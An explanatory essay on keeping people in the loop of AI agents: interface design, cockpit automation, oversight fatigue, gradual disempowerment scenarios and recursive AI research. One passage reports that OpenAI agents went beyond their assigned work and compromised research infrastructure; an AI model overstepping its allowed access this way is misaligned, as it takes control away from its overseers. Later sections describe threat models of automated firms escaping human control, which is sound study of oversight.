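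The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include grouping related actions into one review, enforcing breaks, and having people record their own view before they see the agent's. They also suggest planting known errors in the agent's output to test whether reviewers catch them or just sign off. If reviewers miss most of the planted errors, the company can retrain them, redesign the job or admit that the check isn't working. They acknowledge that companies could also use the data for workplace surveillance.

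Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that better training will eventually make oversight unnecessary, and reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated. That is a good reason to keep overseers now, but it doesn't show that agents will always need them. On that question, they say only that perfect agents are neither realistic nor desirable, because people's needs conflict and failures are part of acting in a human world. However, an agent doesn't have to be perfect to do without an overseer. It only has to be safer alone than with a person watching who is sometimes tired.

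### Granting authority and withdrawing it

Developers expect to hand over control gradually. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under direction, and aims to have an automated researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. Claude Code users also extend their trust gradually.

Companies that use AI in their own products differ in how far they expect to automate. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields including banking, defence and cars. A consultant on underwater vehicles described a customer who wanted to run one by pressing a single button, a project that would have to be split into 250 testable parts. An architect of driver-assistance systems aims for no more than one failure in 100 million hours, a far stricter standard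 than software that drafts internal reports would need.

Two of the researchers had published a five-level ladder of autonomy a year earlier. They now think that a single ladder leaves out more than it shows, and that higher levels of autonomy "are not inherently better". In their view, an agent's authority should match the checks around it, so the right amount of authority at a bank may be too much at a carmaker. Bosch and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis for others to test.

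Developers can also take authority back from AI agents. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had gone beyond their assigned work and compromised some of its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In August it imposed further restrictions on one new model, Astra, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

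People made these decisions while overseeing the agents' work as a whole. But the measures that OpenAI describes are mainly stricter research environments and wider monitoring. The agents kept working within these limits, and the company doesn't report that people went back to approving each of their actions.

The restrictions moved work as well as stopping it. In the week after the August measures, the computing power allocated to training models of Astra's class fell by 59%, but increases for other models made up about 85% of that drop. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its systems comparable to that of its employees. They would examine how the company develops its models, including the work it now leaves to agents.

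## Is removing the human different in kind from improving the interface?

A programmer who switches a coding agent to automatic approval no longer has to click "yes" before each action. The setting saves clicks, which is a normal aim of interface design, but it also lets the agent make decisions that the programmer used to make. If removing people is just the last stage of interface design, designers can do it by fixing one annoyance after another and checking that each fix helps. But if it is a different kind of change, designers who work this way could, without noticing, make a change that deserves its own decision.

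### The argument for continuity

The argument that there is no such line has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A good interface lets a person get a result with less effort.
2. Each improvement takes over a little of the effort that remains.
3. No improvement is special, since each differs from the last only in how much effort it saves.
4. A series of such steps can't end in something of a different kind.
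5. Removing the last of the effort is therefore only the last step of interface design.

Home heating has developed in steps like these. A simple thermostat saved residents from tending the heating all day, and a programmable one saved them from turning the dial every morning and night. A smart thermostat detects when people are at home and adjusts the temperature to their habits.

Skilled work also includes a lot of effort that nobody would miss. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who helped found interactive computing, describes tracking his own working time in 1957. He found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once he spent several hours on calculations to make six sets of experimental results comparable, then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. A computer could have done the calculations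 and left him the part he cared about, which was interpreting the results.

Some technologists would like nearly all interaction to disappear in the same way. In the Institute of Network Cultures' *Algorithms vs Interactions* (2024), the design researcher Nolwenn Maudet gives the example of a fridge that orders food before its owner notices what is missing. She writes that people who hold this ideal regard having to tell a machine what you want as a failure of prediction. Maudet opposes the ideal and thinks anticipating everything would kill interaction design rather than complete it.

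### What happens to the measure of success

The opposing argument is that designers judge their work by how well a person and a machine perform together, and removing the person leaves no joint performance to measure. Their measures include how quickly the person finishes a task, how many mistakes get through, and how well the person understands what is happening. *Flight to the Future* (1997), a National Academies report on air traffic control, quotes the aviation researcher Charles Billings, who defined human-centred automation as automation "designed to work cooperatively with human operators". *Creating Human-Computer Partnerships* (Mackay, 2022) contrasts AI researchers, who measure success by how effective their algorithms are, with researchers in human-computer interaction, who try to improve the interaction and people's skills over time.

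Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Minutes of human effort can fall from 60 to one to zero, and zero is still a valid measurement. But the operator's understanding of the machine is undefined when there is no operator. For a flight without pilots, an airline could report zero minutes of pilot effort, but it couldn't report how well the pilots recovered from a mistake.

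Removing an operator can still leave someone whose performance a designer could study, so the opposing argument goes too far if it denies this. Licklider pointed out that any system people make is meant to help somebody outside it, who may not be its operator. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) presents the modern lift as good interface design because the button lights up to confirm the request and a display shows the car's progress. The change that removed the lift attendant also gave the passenger more control and a better interface, so it helps to specify whose interface is meant.

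### Four positions since 1960

Licklider expected people and computers to work as partners for "a fairly long interim". He thought machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of what it does, and was willing to concede the distant future to them. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone wouldn't do much thinking of military significance before 1980. By Licklider's reading, that left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, describes fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation, so the interim has lasted far longer than 15 years.

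Licklider expected machines to work without people eventually, but he didn't describe this as the last refinement of an interface. He distinguished tools that extend a person, such as a machine that strengthens the arm, from systems in which the person extends the machine. In the second kind, which he called "humanly extended machines", designers had aimed for full automation, fallen short and used operators for the tasks that remained. An operator might work the same number of hours with either kind, so measuring effort doesn't show which one extends the other.

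Douglas Engelbart would have rejected the premise that good design means less effort. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) described the system to improve as a trained person together with tools, language and methods. He imagined a writing machine with a pencil-like reader that could copy passages from old drafts. Copying a passage would save only a little typing, but he expected writers to use the saving to attempt more complicated work and to change how they wrote. If people reinvest the effort they save, improving the interface need not reduce their total effort to zero.

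Engelbart returned to the point almost forty years later in *Improving Our Ability to Improve* (2002), a talk to a conference of librarians. He said that a bulldozer extends a person's ability to dig more than a shovel does but takes more training, and that a tricycle is easier to ride than a bicycle but much less useful. He objected to automation in which the computer "stands over there, apart from the human". Maudet quotes him recalling AI researchers in the 1970s who assumed that the computer should adapt so that people wouldn't have to learn anything, an idea he called "antithetical" to his own. GUIdebook's *Bootstrapping*, a description of Thierry Bardini's history of Engelbart's work, says that others later reduced his goal to making people adapt to supposedly user-friendly technology.

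Engelbart's 1963 chapter also suggests which step might be different in kind. Writing a memo involves planning it, composing it, and producing and distributing copies. Someone also has to choose and supervise these steps, which Engelbart called the executive capability. If a machine takes over the copying, the distribution and much of the composing, the result is still a person with better tools. If it also takes over the choosing and supervising, it is no longer helping a person write.

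Ben Shneiderman, an American computer scientist, attacks the idea that automation and human control lie at opposite ends of one line. He treats them as separate dimensions, so a design can be high or low on each. One of his examples is a pump that gives painkillers to a hospital patient:

| | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| **Little patient control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount | Sensors and software choose the dose |
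| **Much patient control** | The patient squeezes a trigger, and a timer blocks further doses for 6 to 10 minutes | The patient squeezes a trigger, and software sets a safe dose for that patient and explains the limits |

Starting from the fixed drip, a designer can add automation that leaves the patient with nothing to do, or add just as much automation and give the patient more control. If Shneiderman is right, improving a machine doesn't by itself remove the person, because somebody also has to decide to reduce the person's control.

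A weakness of his scheme is that whether control is "high" depends on which decision we look at. Even in the best pump, software can refuse a dose, so the patient has a lot of control over when to ask for one and little over the maximum. He partly acknowledges this problem by calling for objective measures of control and autonomy. He also does not want people in control of everything. An airbag has to work before anybody can react, and he accepts that computers can take more control where conditions are standardised, as in a lift shaft. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a recent review of the field, restates the scheme and treats too much automation and too much human control as separate risks.

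Wendy Mackay, a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, argues for a "computer-in-the-loop" that enhances what people can do, in place of a human in the loop whose input improves an algorithm. She makes this argument in *Human-Computer Partnerships* (2019), a statement on the website of her group, ExSitu. Her reasons go back to a study of an email system that she began in 1988 and described in *Computer in the Loop*, an interview with a software company. The designers expected people to write rules that would sort their messages before they read them, but many people read their mail first and then used the rules to file it. A system that did only what its designers thought people needed would not have supported this use.

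### A cockpit that loses one task a year

Suppose an airliner has a single pilot, and its manufacturer takes over one of the pilot's tasks each year for eight years. Four tests show what changes:

- **Whose performance are the designers improving?** If replacing an average pilot with an excellent one would make flights safer, it is the performance of the pilot and aircraft together. If it would make no difference, it is the aircraft's alone.
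- **What does the aircraft do if the pilot stays silent?**
- **Who can stop it in time?**
- **Can the airline undo the change by giving the task back?**

| Year | Task taken over | Whose performance | If the pilot stays silent | Who can stop it | Can the airline undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holding height and heading | Pilot and aircraft | Holds what the pilot set | Pilot | At once |
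| 2 | Adjusting engine power | Pilot and aircraft | Holds the speed the pilot set | Pilot | At once |
| 3 | Working out routes around storms | Pilot and aircraft | Stays on the old route | Pilot | At once |
| 4 | Approving those routes | Pilot and aircraft | Takes the new route | Pilot | At once |
| 5 | Landing | Pilot and aircraft | Lands | Pilot | After practice |
| 6 | Dealing with faults | Mostly the aircraft | Chooses a remedy | Pilot, if there is time | After retraining |
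| 7 | Overriding the aircraft | Aircraft | Carries on, as it would if the pilot objected | Ground control centre | After refitting the cockpit |
| 8 | Keeping watch | Aircraft | No pilot on board | Ground control centre | After refitting the cockpit and hiring crews |

Year 4 saves the pilot very little work, perhaps three button presses per flight. But the aircraft now follows a route that the pilot ignores, whereas in year 3 such a route had no effect. This is the step from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

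Pilots care about this difference. *Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences* surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred systems that act only with their explicit consent, most often citing control as the reason. Under heavy workload or time pressure, or when a task wasn't critical, their preference shifted towards systems that start on their own. Of the pilots surveyed, 78.2% had at some time been surprised by automation. The survey recorded preferences, not accidents, so it doesn't show which arrangement is safer. But a change in kind can be an improvement. If the pilot faints near a storm, the year 4 aircraft goes around it, while the year 3 aircraft flies into it.

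The Year 7 change saves no routine work, because the pilot may not have overridden the aircraft for years. A manufacturer counting the pilot's effort would record almost no change. But even the best pilot can no longer affect the flight, and the power to stop the aircraft has moved to the ground.

A person can also lose that power while the switch is still there. Boeing 737 MAX pilots had no training in overriding the software behind that aircraft's crashes because, according to Shneiderman, the software's designers believed it could not fail. Sometimes the person knows what to do but has no time to do it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of high-speed trading algorithms that could upset a market before any trader reacts, which makes the traders' authority meaningless.

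The last column has no sharp boundary. Pilots lose the ability to land by hand gradually, but an airline can't safely give the task back to them after enough years without practice. An airline that followed the "cliff-edge" principle would avoid the period between manual and fully automated flight by keeping the pilot in control until the aircraft could do everything, then making all the changes in the table at once.

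By these tests, removing the human in year 8 is a smaller change than the one in year 4 or year 7, even though it saves a whole salary and is the only change a passenger would notice. The continuity argument is right that removing the human is a small step by then, but some earlier steps differed in more than how much effort they saved.

### The tests applied to real systems

| System | Whose performance | If the person stays silent | Who can stop it | Can the change be undone? |
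|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checker that underlines words | Writer and software | Word stays as typed | Writer | At once |
| Autopilot | Crew and aircraft | Keeps flying as set, within its limits | Pilots | At once, if the pilots are in practice |
| Driverless metro | Trains and control centre | Trains keep running | Control centre staff | After hiring drivers, and sometimes rebuilding trains |
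| Coding agent with automatic approval | Mostly the agent | Keeps working | User, if watching | The setting can, but some actions can't |

A spell-checker that replaces words automatically fails the silence test, since a writer who does nothing gets the software's word. It passes the other three because the writer sees the correction, can retype the word and can switch the feature off. Nobody would say it has removed the writer, so failing one test is not enough to count as removing the human.

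A pilot can safely leave an autopilot alone only in the conditions it was designed for. In *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems*, Xu, Dainoff and colleagues (2021) note that pilots must take over immediately in abnormal situations outside that design. They distinguish autonomous systems from automated ones by whether they have some human-like ability to learn, reason or adapt, not by how much they do. By that standard, a lift is only automated, although it has no operator, while a coding agent could count as autonomous even if it asks permission for every action. A machine's abilities and a person's role can therefore change separately.

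The driverless metro looks completely different from the autopilot if we compare drivers with pilots, but to a passenger it may hardly differ from an ordinary metro. In slides for the talk *Human-Computer Partnerships*, Mackay (2018) contrasts taking a taxi, where the driver is in control, with driving a motorcycle, where the user is, and riding a horse, where the two share control. Metro passengers were always in the position of someone taking a taxi. They never steered the train, so they lost no control when the driver's role ended, and their own role barely changed.

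The coding agent's user can stop approving its actions without any improvement in the machine, because the same model waits for permission under one setting and carries on without it under another. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that autonomy can be a "deliberate design decision" rather than an inevitable result of greater capability. It recommends measuring autonomy separately from capability, partly by how much user involvement an agent asks for. But Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers judge agents largely by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as a separate matter. A developer using those measures would see only a benefit in removing a prompt that users always approve.

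### Results to judge and actions to authorise

Mitchell and colleagues, who worry about oversight of agents, consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search results and autocomplete. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. Judging a document is also much easier than keeping track of a many-step plan while an agent carries it out.

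The contrast is useful, but it combines two differences. One is how much the person has to understand. The other is what happens if the person does nothing, and here an agent that waits for approval resembles a search engine, because in both cases nothing follows from silence. Suppose somebody is looking for a hotel, and the software improves in small steps:

1. It lists hotels.
2. It puts the ones she is likely to prefer at the top.
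3. It fills in the booking form for the best one and waits for her to confirm.
4. It books that hotel unless she cancels within an hour.
5. It books the hotel and tells her afterwards.

The third version already does most of the work for her, but she still has to choose to spend the money. In the fourth, the money can be spent without that choice, while she is in a meeting. Mitchell and colleagues' distinction between results and actions falls somewhere around the third version, where she judges a result and authorises an action with the same click.

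Software can also infer too much from what people do or fail to do. Maudet mentions a viewer who stops watching a series in the middle of the first episode. The recommendation system infers that she dislikes it, when she may just have had an important phone call. That mistake gets her a poor film suggestion, but an agent that takes silence as consent could make the same mistake with her money.

### How small steps lead to a different kind of system

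A founder who owns 55% of a company sells one percentage point every year. Each sale may bring in about the same amount of money, but the one that takes her from 50% to 49% lets the other shareholders outvote her. Looking only at the money would not show which sale mattered, just as looking only at the pilot's workload would not show that years 4 and 7 mattered.

A change in kind can happen without a threshold. Pilots' skill fades gradually, and the airline still ends up unable to return to manual landings. The continuity argument therefore fails in two ways. Some steps change the system in kind even though they save little effort, and a series of steps can change it in kind even when no single step does.

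One of several good answers in defense of continuity is that designers already cross such thresholds in ordinary interfaces. Automatic spelling correction changes a word unless the writer objects. In Shneiderman's account, pilots can't engage reverse thrust in flight because the system waits until a landing-gear sensor shows that the aircraft is on the ground. Both are familiar features of good design, but each affects a single action and leaves the person in charge of the rest. The writer can still rewrite the sentence, and the pilot can still fly the aircraft. In year 7, the pilot loses every remaining way of affecting the flight.

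Another answer is that critics mistake chores for decisions. The company that interviewed Mackay agrees with her that software should keep adapting after its release, but expects the software to do most of this itself. Nearly two thirds of the 51 people in one of her studies said they lacked the time to customise their programs. The company argues that when a model makes a good change that the user can see and reverse, it spares the user a chore, while Mackay would count the same change as a decision taken away from the user.

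Often the same task is a chore in some cases and a decision in others. Approving a route around a storm is a chore if the detour adds two minutes, but a decision if it uses most of the spare fuel. A designer can automate the chore and leave the decision to a person, for example by having the aircraft take short detours automatically and require approval for long ones. This is still stepwise improvement, but the designer has to sort cases by what is at stake as well as by how much effort they take.

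The best answer to the claim that removing the human leaves no joint performance to study is that a person can reappear as a supervisor of the wider system. Shneiderman expects that cars will eventually need less control from drivers and more from regional centres that manage thousands of vehicles, much as air traffic control manages planes. Designers could then study how well a controller and a fleet perform together, and improve that interface in the usual way. For the controller, the change is continuous with other interface work, even though it removes the driver or pilot.

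That answer works only if the controller does better on the tests than the pilot of year 7. Suppose one controller oversees 50 aircraft, and a line of storms leads 20 of them to propose new routes at once, each with 30 seconds for a veto. The controller has a second and a half to consider each route. Designers could give the controller a real say by grouping the routes or having the aircraft wait longer. If they instead removed the vetoes as a nuisance, the control centre would have reached the same stage as the cockpit in year 4.

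## What would follow if every loop ran without people?

An online shop's warehouse sends out 100,000 parcels a day. Robots bring shelves to 40 people, who pick out whatever the machines can't grip. Better grippers and more uniform packaging might remove those 40 jobs, much as power doors and automatic levelling helped to remove the lift attendant's. The total claim is that the people who repair the robots, build them, improve them and decide what the warehouse is for can all be removed too.

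### Climbing out of the warehouse

The table shows the human hours worked in this invented warehouse and its enclosing loops, the miner's as well as the picker's. It assumes that the warehouse has 1,000 robots, each of which takes 500 hours of human work to make and lasts five years.

| Loop | Human hours a day | What people still do | What closing the loop would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | 320 | Pick awkward items, clear jams | Grippers that can handle the whole catalogue, or a smaller catalogue |
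| Repair | 80 | Find faults, replace worn parts | Robots that can mend one another |
| Redesign | 16 | Improve the software and the layout | AI that picks what to improve and can tell whether it worked |
| Making the robots | 274 | Mine, refine, assemble, transport | An unattended supply chain that reaches back to the ore |
| Choosing goals | 6 | Decide what to stock and how fast to deliver | A machine that decides what counts as good service |
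| Ownership | 2 | Appoint managers, take the profit, sell or close the business | Property that belongs to a machine, or to nobody |

If the shop replaces the 40 pickers with 500 more robots, it removes 320 hours of human work a day from the warehouse but adds 137 in the mines and factories that supply it. The total falls from 698 hours to 515, not counting any extra repairs, and making robots accounts for 80% of the remaining hours.

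That row is also the hardest to close, because it contains whole industries. A factory that makes robots has its own operation, repair and redesign loops, and so do the chip plant and the power station that supply it. But engineers might not have to close each of these loops separately. A robot that could repair any warehouse robot could probably repair much factory machinery too, so one advance might remove similar human roles from many loops.

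People remain at every level today, though some levels are much closer than others to running without them. Lifts and telephone exchanges operate unattended, but an engineer still comes when one breaks. At one AI company, AI already leads part of the redesign work, under supervision. The evidence on manufacturing is older and less encouraging. In 2018, Tesla failed to automate most of the final assembly of a car, which is only the last of many stages in making one.

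The last two rows account for eight of the 698 hours, or about 1%. The shop could eliminate the other 99% and people would still decide what the warehouse is for. Removing those last roles would save hardly any wages, so anyone who thinks they will disappear has to give another reason why they would.

### Companies that trade with each other

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), an essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes one possible outcome, which he calls the "production web". In the story, software firms sell an assistant that studies a company's cash flow and working methods and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the assistant can direct staff without their help. Companies that hand over more decisions to it close deals faster, and the others fall behind. Eventually the automated companies in materials,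 construction, utilities and manufacturing can supply one another with everything they need.

The companies sell people many goods at very low prices. Their board members can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time everybody agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies then gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, until nobody can survive.

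Taken as an argument, the story has five premises:

1. A company gains speed or saves money when it removes a slow human step.
2. Companies that keep such steps lose business to companies that don't.
3. Automated companies can eventually get everything they need from one another.
4. What they pursue, which is roughly maximum production, differs from what is good for people.
5. When the difference becomes obvious, nobody can stop them at a bearable cost.

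Critch thinks it matters little who takes which step. In one version of the story, the software replaces managers before engineers, and in another, engineers go first. In a third, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but business moves to countries with looser rules, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and that friend catches up.

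He also describes competitive pressure as a control loop that keeps production on course by eliminating slower processes, including human ones. The market is then a loop around every company, and no person sets that loop's goal.

Such a loop can work without any manager changing her mind. Suppose that companies with people in charge produce 90% of output and grow by 5% a year, while unattended companies produce 10% and grow by 15%. After about 24 years, the unattended companies produce half of all output, although no company has switched from one kind to the other. Persuading one company to keep its managers would barely affect this shift. A tax or rule that closed the gap in growth would stop it, and Critch accordingly recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as building AI systems that care about people.

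The first two premises have some support. The software company whose developers doubled their output stopped reviewing many of its code changes by hand. But a human step can pay for itself by preventing expensive mistakes, so competition doesn't remove every one. The third premise assumes much more, and the fourth depends on it, because a company that sells mainly to people has to keep pleasing them. Critch offers the story to illustrate a mechanism and doesn't say when it would happen or how likely it is.

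### What the RNA lost

In biology, selection can remove what is no longer needed. Kaj Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* describes a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put RNA from a virus into a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself. He moved some of the copies to a fresh dish and kept repeating this. A virus normally has to make a protein coat, but in the dish the instructions for making one only slowed the copying, so strands that had lost such instructions outcompeted the others. By Sotala's account, the RNA shrank from 4,500 bases, the units of its code, to 220 over 74 generations.

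Sotala worries that technology will do something similar to people by loosening the constraints that made human traits useful. Similarly, a company keeps its human steps while customers, technology or the law require them, but once nothing does, a rival without those steps outgrows it. Competition can produce this outcome even if nobody wants it, just as selection removed the strands' instructions for a coat.

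But the analogy fails in an important way, because Spiegelman supplied the raw materials and moved the strands, so a person was running the enclosing loops all along. The shortest strands could copy quickly only because he did everything else. An economy without people would have no experimenter, and companies that dropped mining and repair to save time would soon stop working. If anything, the experiment suggests that the fastest copiers may be the most dependent on outside help.

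Spiegelman's RNA strands also couldn't change the rule that selected them, whereas a legislature can ban a profitable practice for every competitor at once. Companies also have to do more than multiply, because they need credit, licences and customers who trust them. A commenter on the essay observes that human development has so far gone in the opposite direction from the RNA.

### Institutions that no longer need people

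Critch's argument begins with competition between companies, while Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, begin with society's dependence on people. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People influence these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need human work and thought to run, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society that could run without human work and thought.

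If AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike achieves nothing when machines can replace the strikers, and a boycott achieves little when the boycotters have no income to withhold. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Losses in one area then spread to others, since companies can use money to influence laws that then bring them more money. By the end of this process, which doesn't require any AI system to rebel, people can no longer command enough resources to shape their future, or perhaps even to survive.

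The economic part of the argument rests on two American figures: consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Someone can buy a coffee because she was paid to do something useful for somebody else. If machines do that work instead, she loses her wages, and businesses have less reason to produce coffee unless she gets money some other way.

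States depend on people for taxes, security and law. A government that taxes wages has a reason to pay for schools. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order, and officials and judges use discretion when they apply a rule. A government that taxed AI companies, patrolled with machines and had software draft and interpret its laws would have much less to lose by ignoring its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and tend to answer less to their citizens. Norway is an exception. It was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards, which suggests that institutions can outlast the dependence on citizens that helped to create them. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries, courts and army, so it is only a partial test.

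People might lose influence while their lives improved. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, for example because AI companies bid up the price of land and energy. The paper also presents a simplified model in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before automation is complete. A worker in the early stages might reasonably conclude from her rising pay that the warnings were wrong.

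Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and sharing out the money would shift the burden onto the state. Citizens who live on government payments would need the government more than ever, while the government would no longer need their taxes. This remedy may solve the economic problem but take away some of the power citizens had to keep the state in check.

### Hands without the deciding

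In the scenario in Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), people hand decisions over to AI while they still do the physical work. At first, AI is very good at thinking but has too few robots, so it directs human workers. Autonomous robots then build more robots, and finally machines manufacture things atom by atom.

The warehouse's repair loop illustrates the first of these changes. A mechanic wears a camera and an earpiece, and an AI model tells him which panel to open and which part to replace. He needs steady hands but no training. The repair row would still show 80 human hours a day, or perhaps more if such workers were cheap, but nobody in the warehouse would diagnose faults any longer. Human hours are the best measure of whether people are still needed, but they would not reflect this change at all.

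People disagree about how much such direction would raise output. In a comment on Davidson and Hadshar's post, a reader relays David Manheim's criticism that their estimate relies too heavily on a normal distribution of worker quality. Suppose AI could bring everybody up to the level of the best worker in 1,000. If quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 25% of the average, that worker is about 1.8 times as good as average. If the distribution is strongly skewed, with a few people far ahead of the rest, the same worker might be 13 times as good. Manheim thinks the skewed distribution fits real data better, in which case the scenario understates the gain.

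AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses robot prices to answer part of the common objection that the physical world is slow. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid robot for around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. If it worked at half the speed and spent half its time charging or under repair, it would still pay for itself in about 24 weeks.

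A short payback time would make companies want the robots, but making them could still be slow, since a mine or a chip plant can take years to build. High profits would draw money and effort into shortening those delays, so slow supply is more likely to postpone the scenario than to prevent it.

The time governments have to respond would depend on how quickly the number of robots doubles. A million robots must double ten times to exceed a billion, which would take ten years at one doubling a year and ten weeks at one a week. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week and the limits that natural resources would impose. They also consider whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage. If so, a democracy whose voters wanted to go slowly would face the same pressure as Critch's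 cautious companies.

### What anybody has seen so far

All these arguments combine things that people have observed with things that nobody has.

| Step in the argument | Observed | Not observed |
|---|---|---|
| Competition removes slow human steps | A software company leaving about a third of its code changes without human review | A group of companies that needs nothing from people |
| Institutions neglect people they don't need | States with oil income that answer less to their citizens | A state that lives mainly on taxing AI |
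| Selection removes what copying doesn't need | RNA in Spiegelman's dishes | An economy that sheds people and keeps running |
| Machines build machines | Humanoid robots on sale | Robots that make robots, from ore to final test, without people |

The right-hand column contains forecasts. They describe outcomes without precedent, so we can't use the observed cases to estimate how probable they are. The lack of precedent doesn't refute them, though, because the first society to automate everything would have none.

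### Control without operating anything

The most direct objection is that people can control a system without working in it. A retired couple can own small parts of hundreds of companies through a pension fund without running any of them, and a child can own a factory. The law doesn't require people to be useful in order to own property or vote, so people could keep the roles in the last two rows of the warehouse table even after the loops in all the other rows ran without them.

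For this to work, owners need to know what their companies are doing, which the board members in Critch's story no longer do. They also need to be able to stop a company without ruining themselves, and somebody has to enforce their rights. At present a court can send bailiffs. If machines took over that job too, owners' rights would be secure only as long as the machines obeyed. Even perfect enforcement would protect only people who own something. If a few people owned nearly everything, everyone else would have to rely on their votes.

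People's share of capital can also shrink without anyone taking anything from them. Suppose the law allowed AI systems to own property, and that they started with 1% of all capital and earned 10% a year, while people held the other 99% and earned 5%. If both sides reinvested everything, the AI systems would own half after about 99 years. By then people's capital would have grown more than a hundredfold, so this would be a comfortable form of relative disempowerment. It would happen sooner if people spent some of their income. Legislators could prevent it by taxing away the difference in returns or by not letting AI systems own property.

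Voters may act long before every loop runs without people. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios of this kind include only feedback that makes matters worse and omit the conflict that would counteract it. He points out that people respond to what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of losing control to AI could therefore cause upheaval before any AI system could take control.

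Jedlička is right that the scenarios include little about conflict, but Kulveit and colleagues do explain why people wouldn't notice and resist: companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. So the disagreement is about whether resistance comes early enough and stays strong enough.

In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects, according to a report in The Economist cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The residents who objected had no role in operating any AI system. But a cancelled project can reappear in another county or country, so local victories don't show that people could halt the process everywhere.

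### Would people pay for people?

Some customers might prefer a human waiter, nurse or music teacher even if a machine did the job well. Such jobs could survive the automation of everything else, because customers are partly paying for a person's presence. It is hard to predict how many would survive. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI can supply unlimited patience and affection, and that a growing number of people already describe AI models as close friends.

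These jobs also need customers with money. Suppose people spend half their income on one another's services and the other half on goods from automated companies. If they receive $100 from shares or government payments, they spend $50 of it on services. Whoever earns that $50 spends $25 on services, and so on, until the wages add up to another $100. Without the original $100, the wages would disappear too, because half the money goes to the automated companies each time people spend it. A preference for human service therefore adds to the income that people get from ownership or the state, but can't replace it.

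It also does not affect most control loops. A town full of human waiters and music teachers could still depend on power stations, farms and banks that nobody in the town understood or could stop.

### Is the research loop strong enough?

Much of the fear that all this could happen quickly comes from one enclosing loop, in which AI helps design better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when that loop would produce what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as researchers and computing power for training.

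AI developers keep finding algorithms that reach the same capability with less computing, and Cunningham and colleagues call the size of this saving algorithmic efficiency. Past data suggest that efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. If so, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles, just to keep progress at a steady percentage rate. The question is whether better AI can supply that extra effort by itself. The condition is

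r × e × c > 1

where r is the return to research, e is the extra research effort that comes from one more point of AI capability, and c is the gain in capability from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. They take r to be about 1 and c to be about 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. Each point would then have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

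Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. It is based on the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported from using AI after the company's models had improved by about 16 points. Passing the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points. At 9% a point, doubling efficiency gives researchers only about one and a half times as much effort, when they need twice as much. By this estimate, the loop speeds up research but isn't strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

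The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overstated their gain, which would put the true figure below 9%. But they also list an estimate that efficiency is growing tenfold a year rather than threefold. At that rate, with the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

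The loop also appears to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. The models released in 2025 did better half the time, and in April 2026 a newer one did better 64% of the time.

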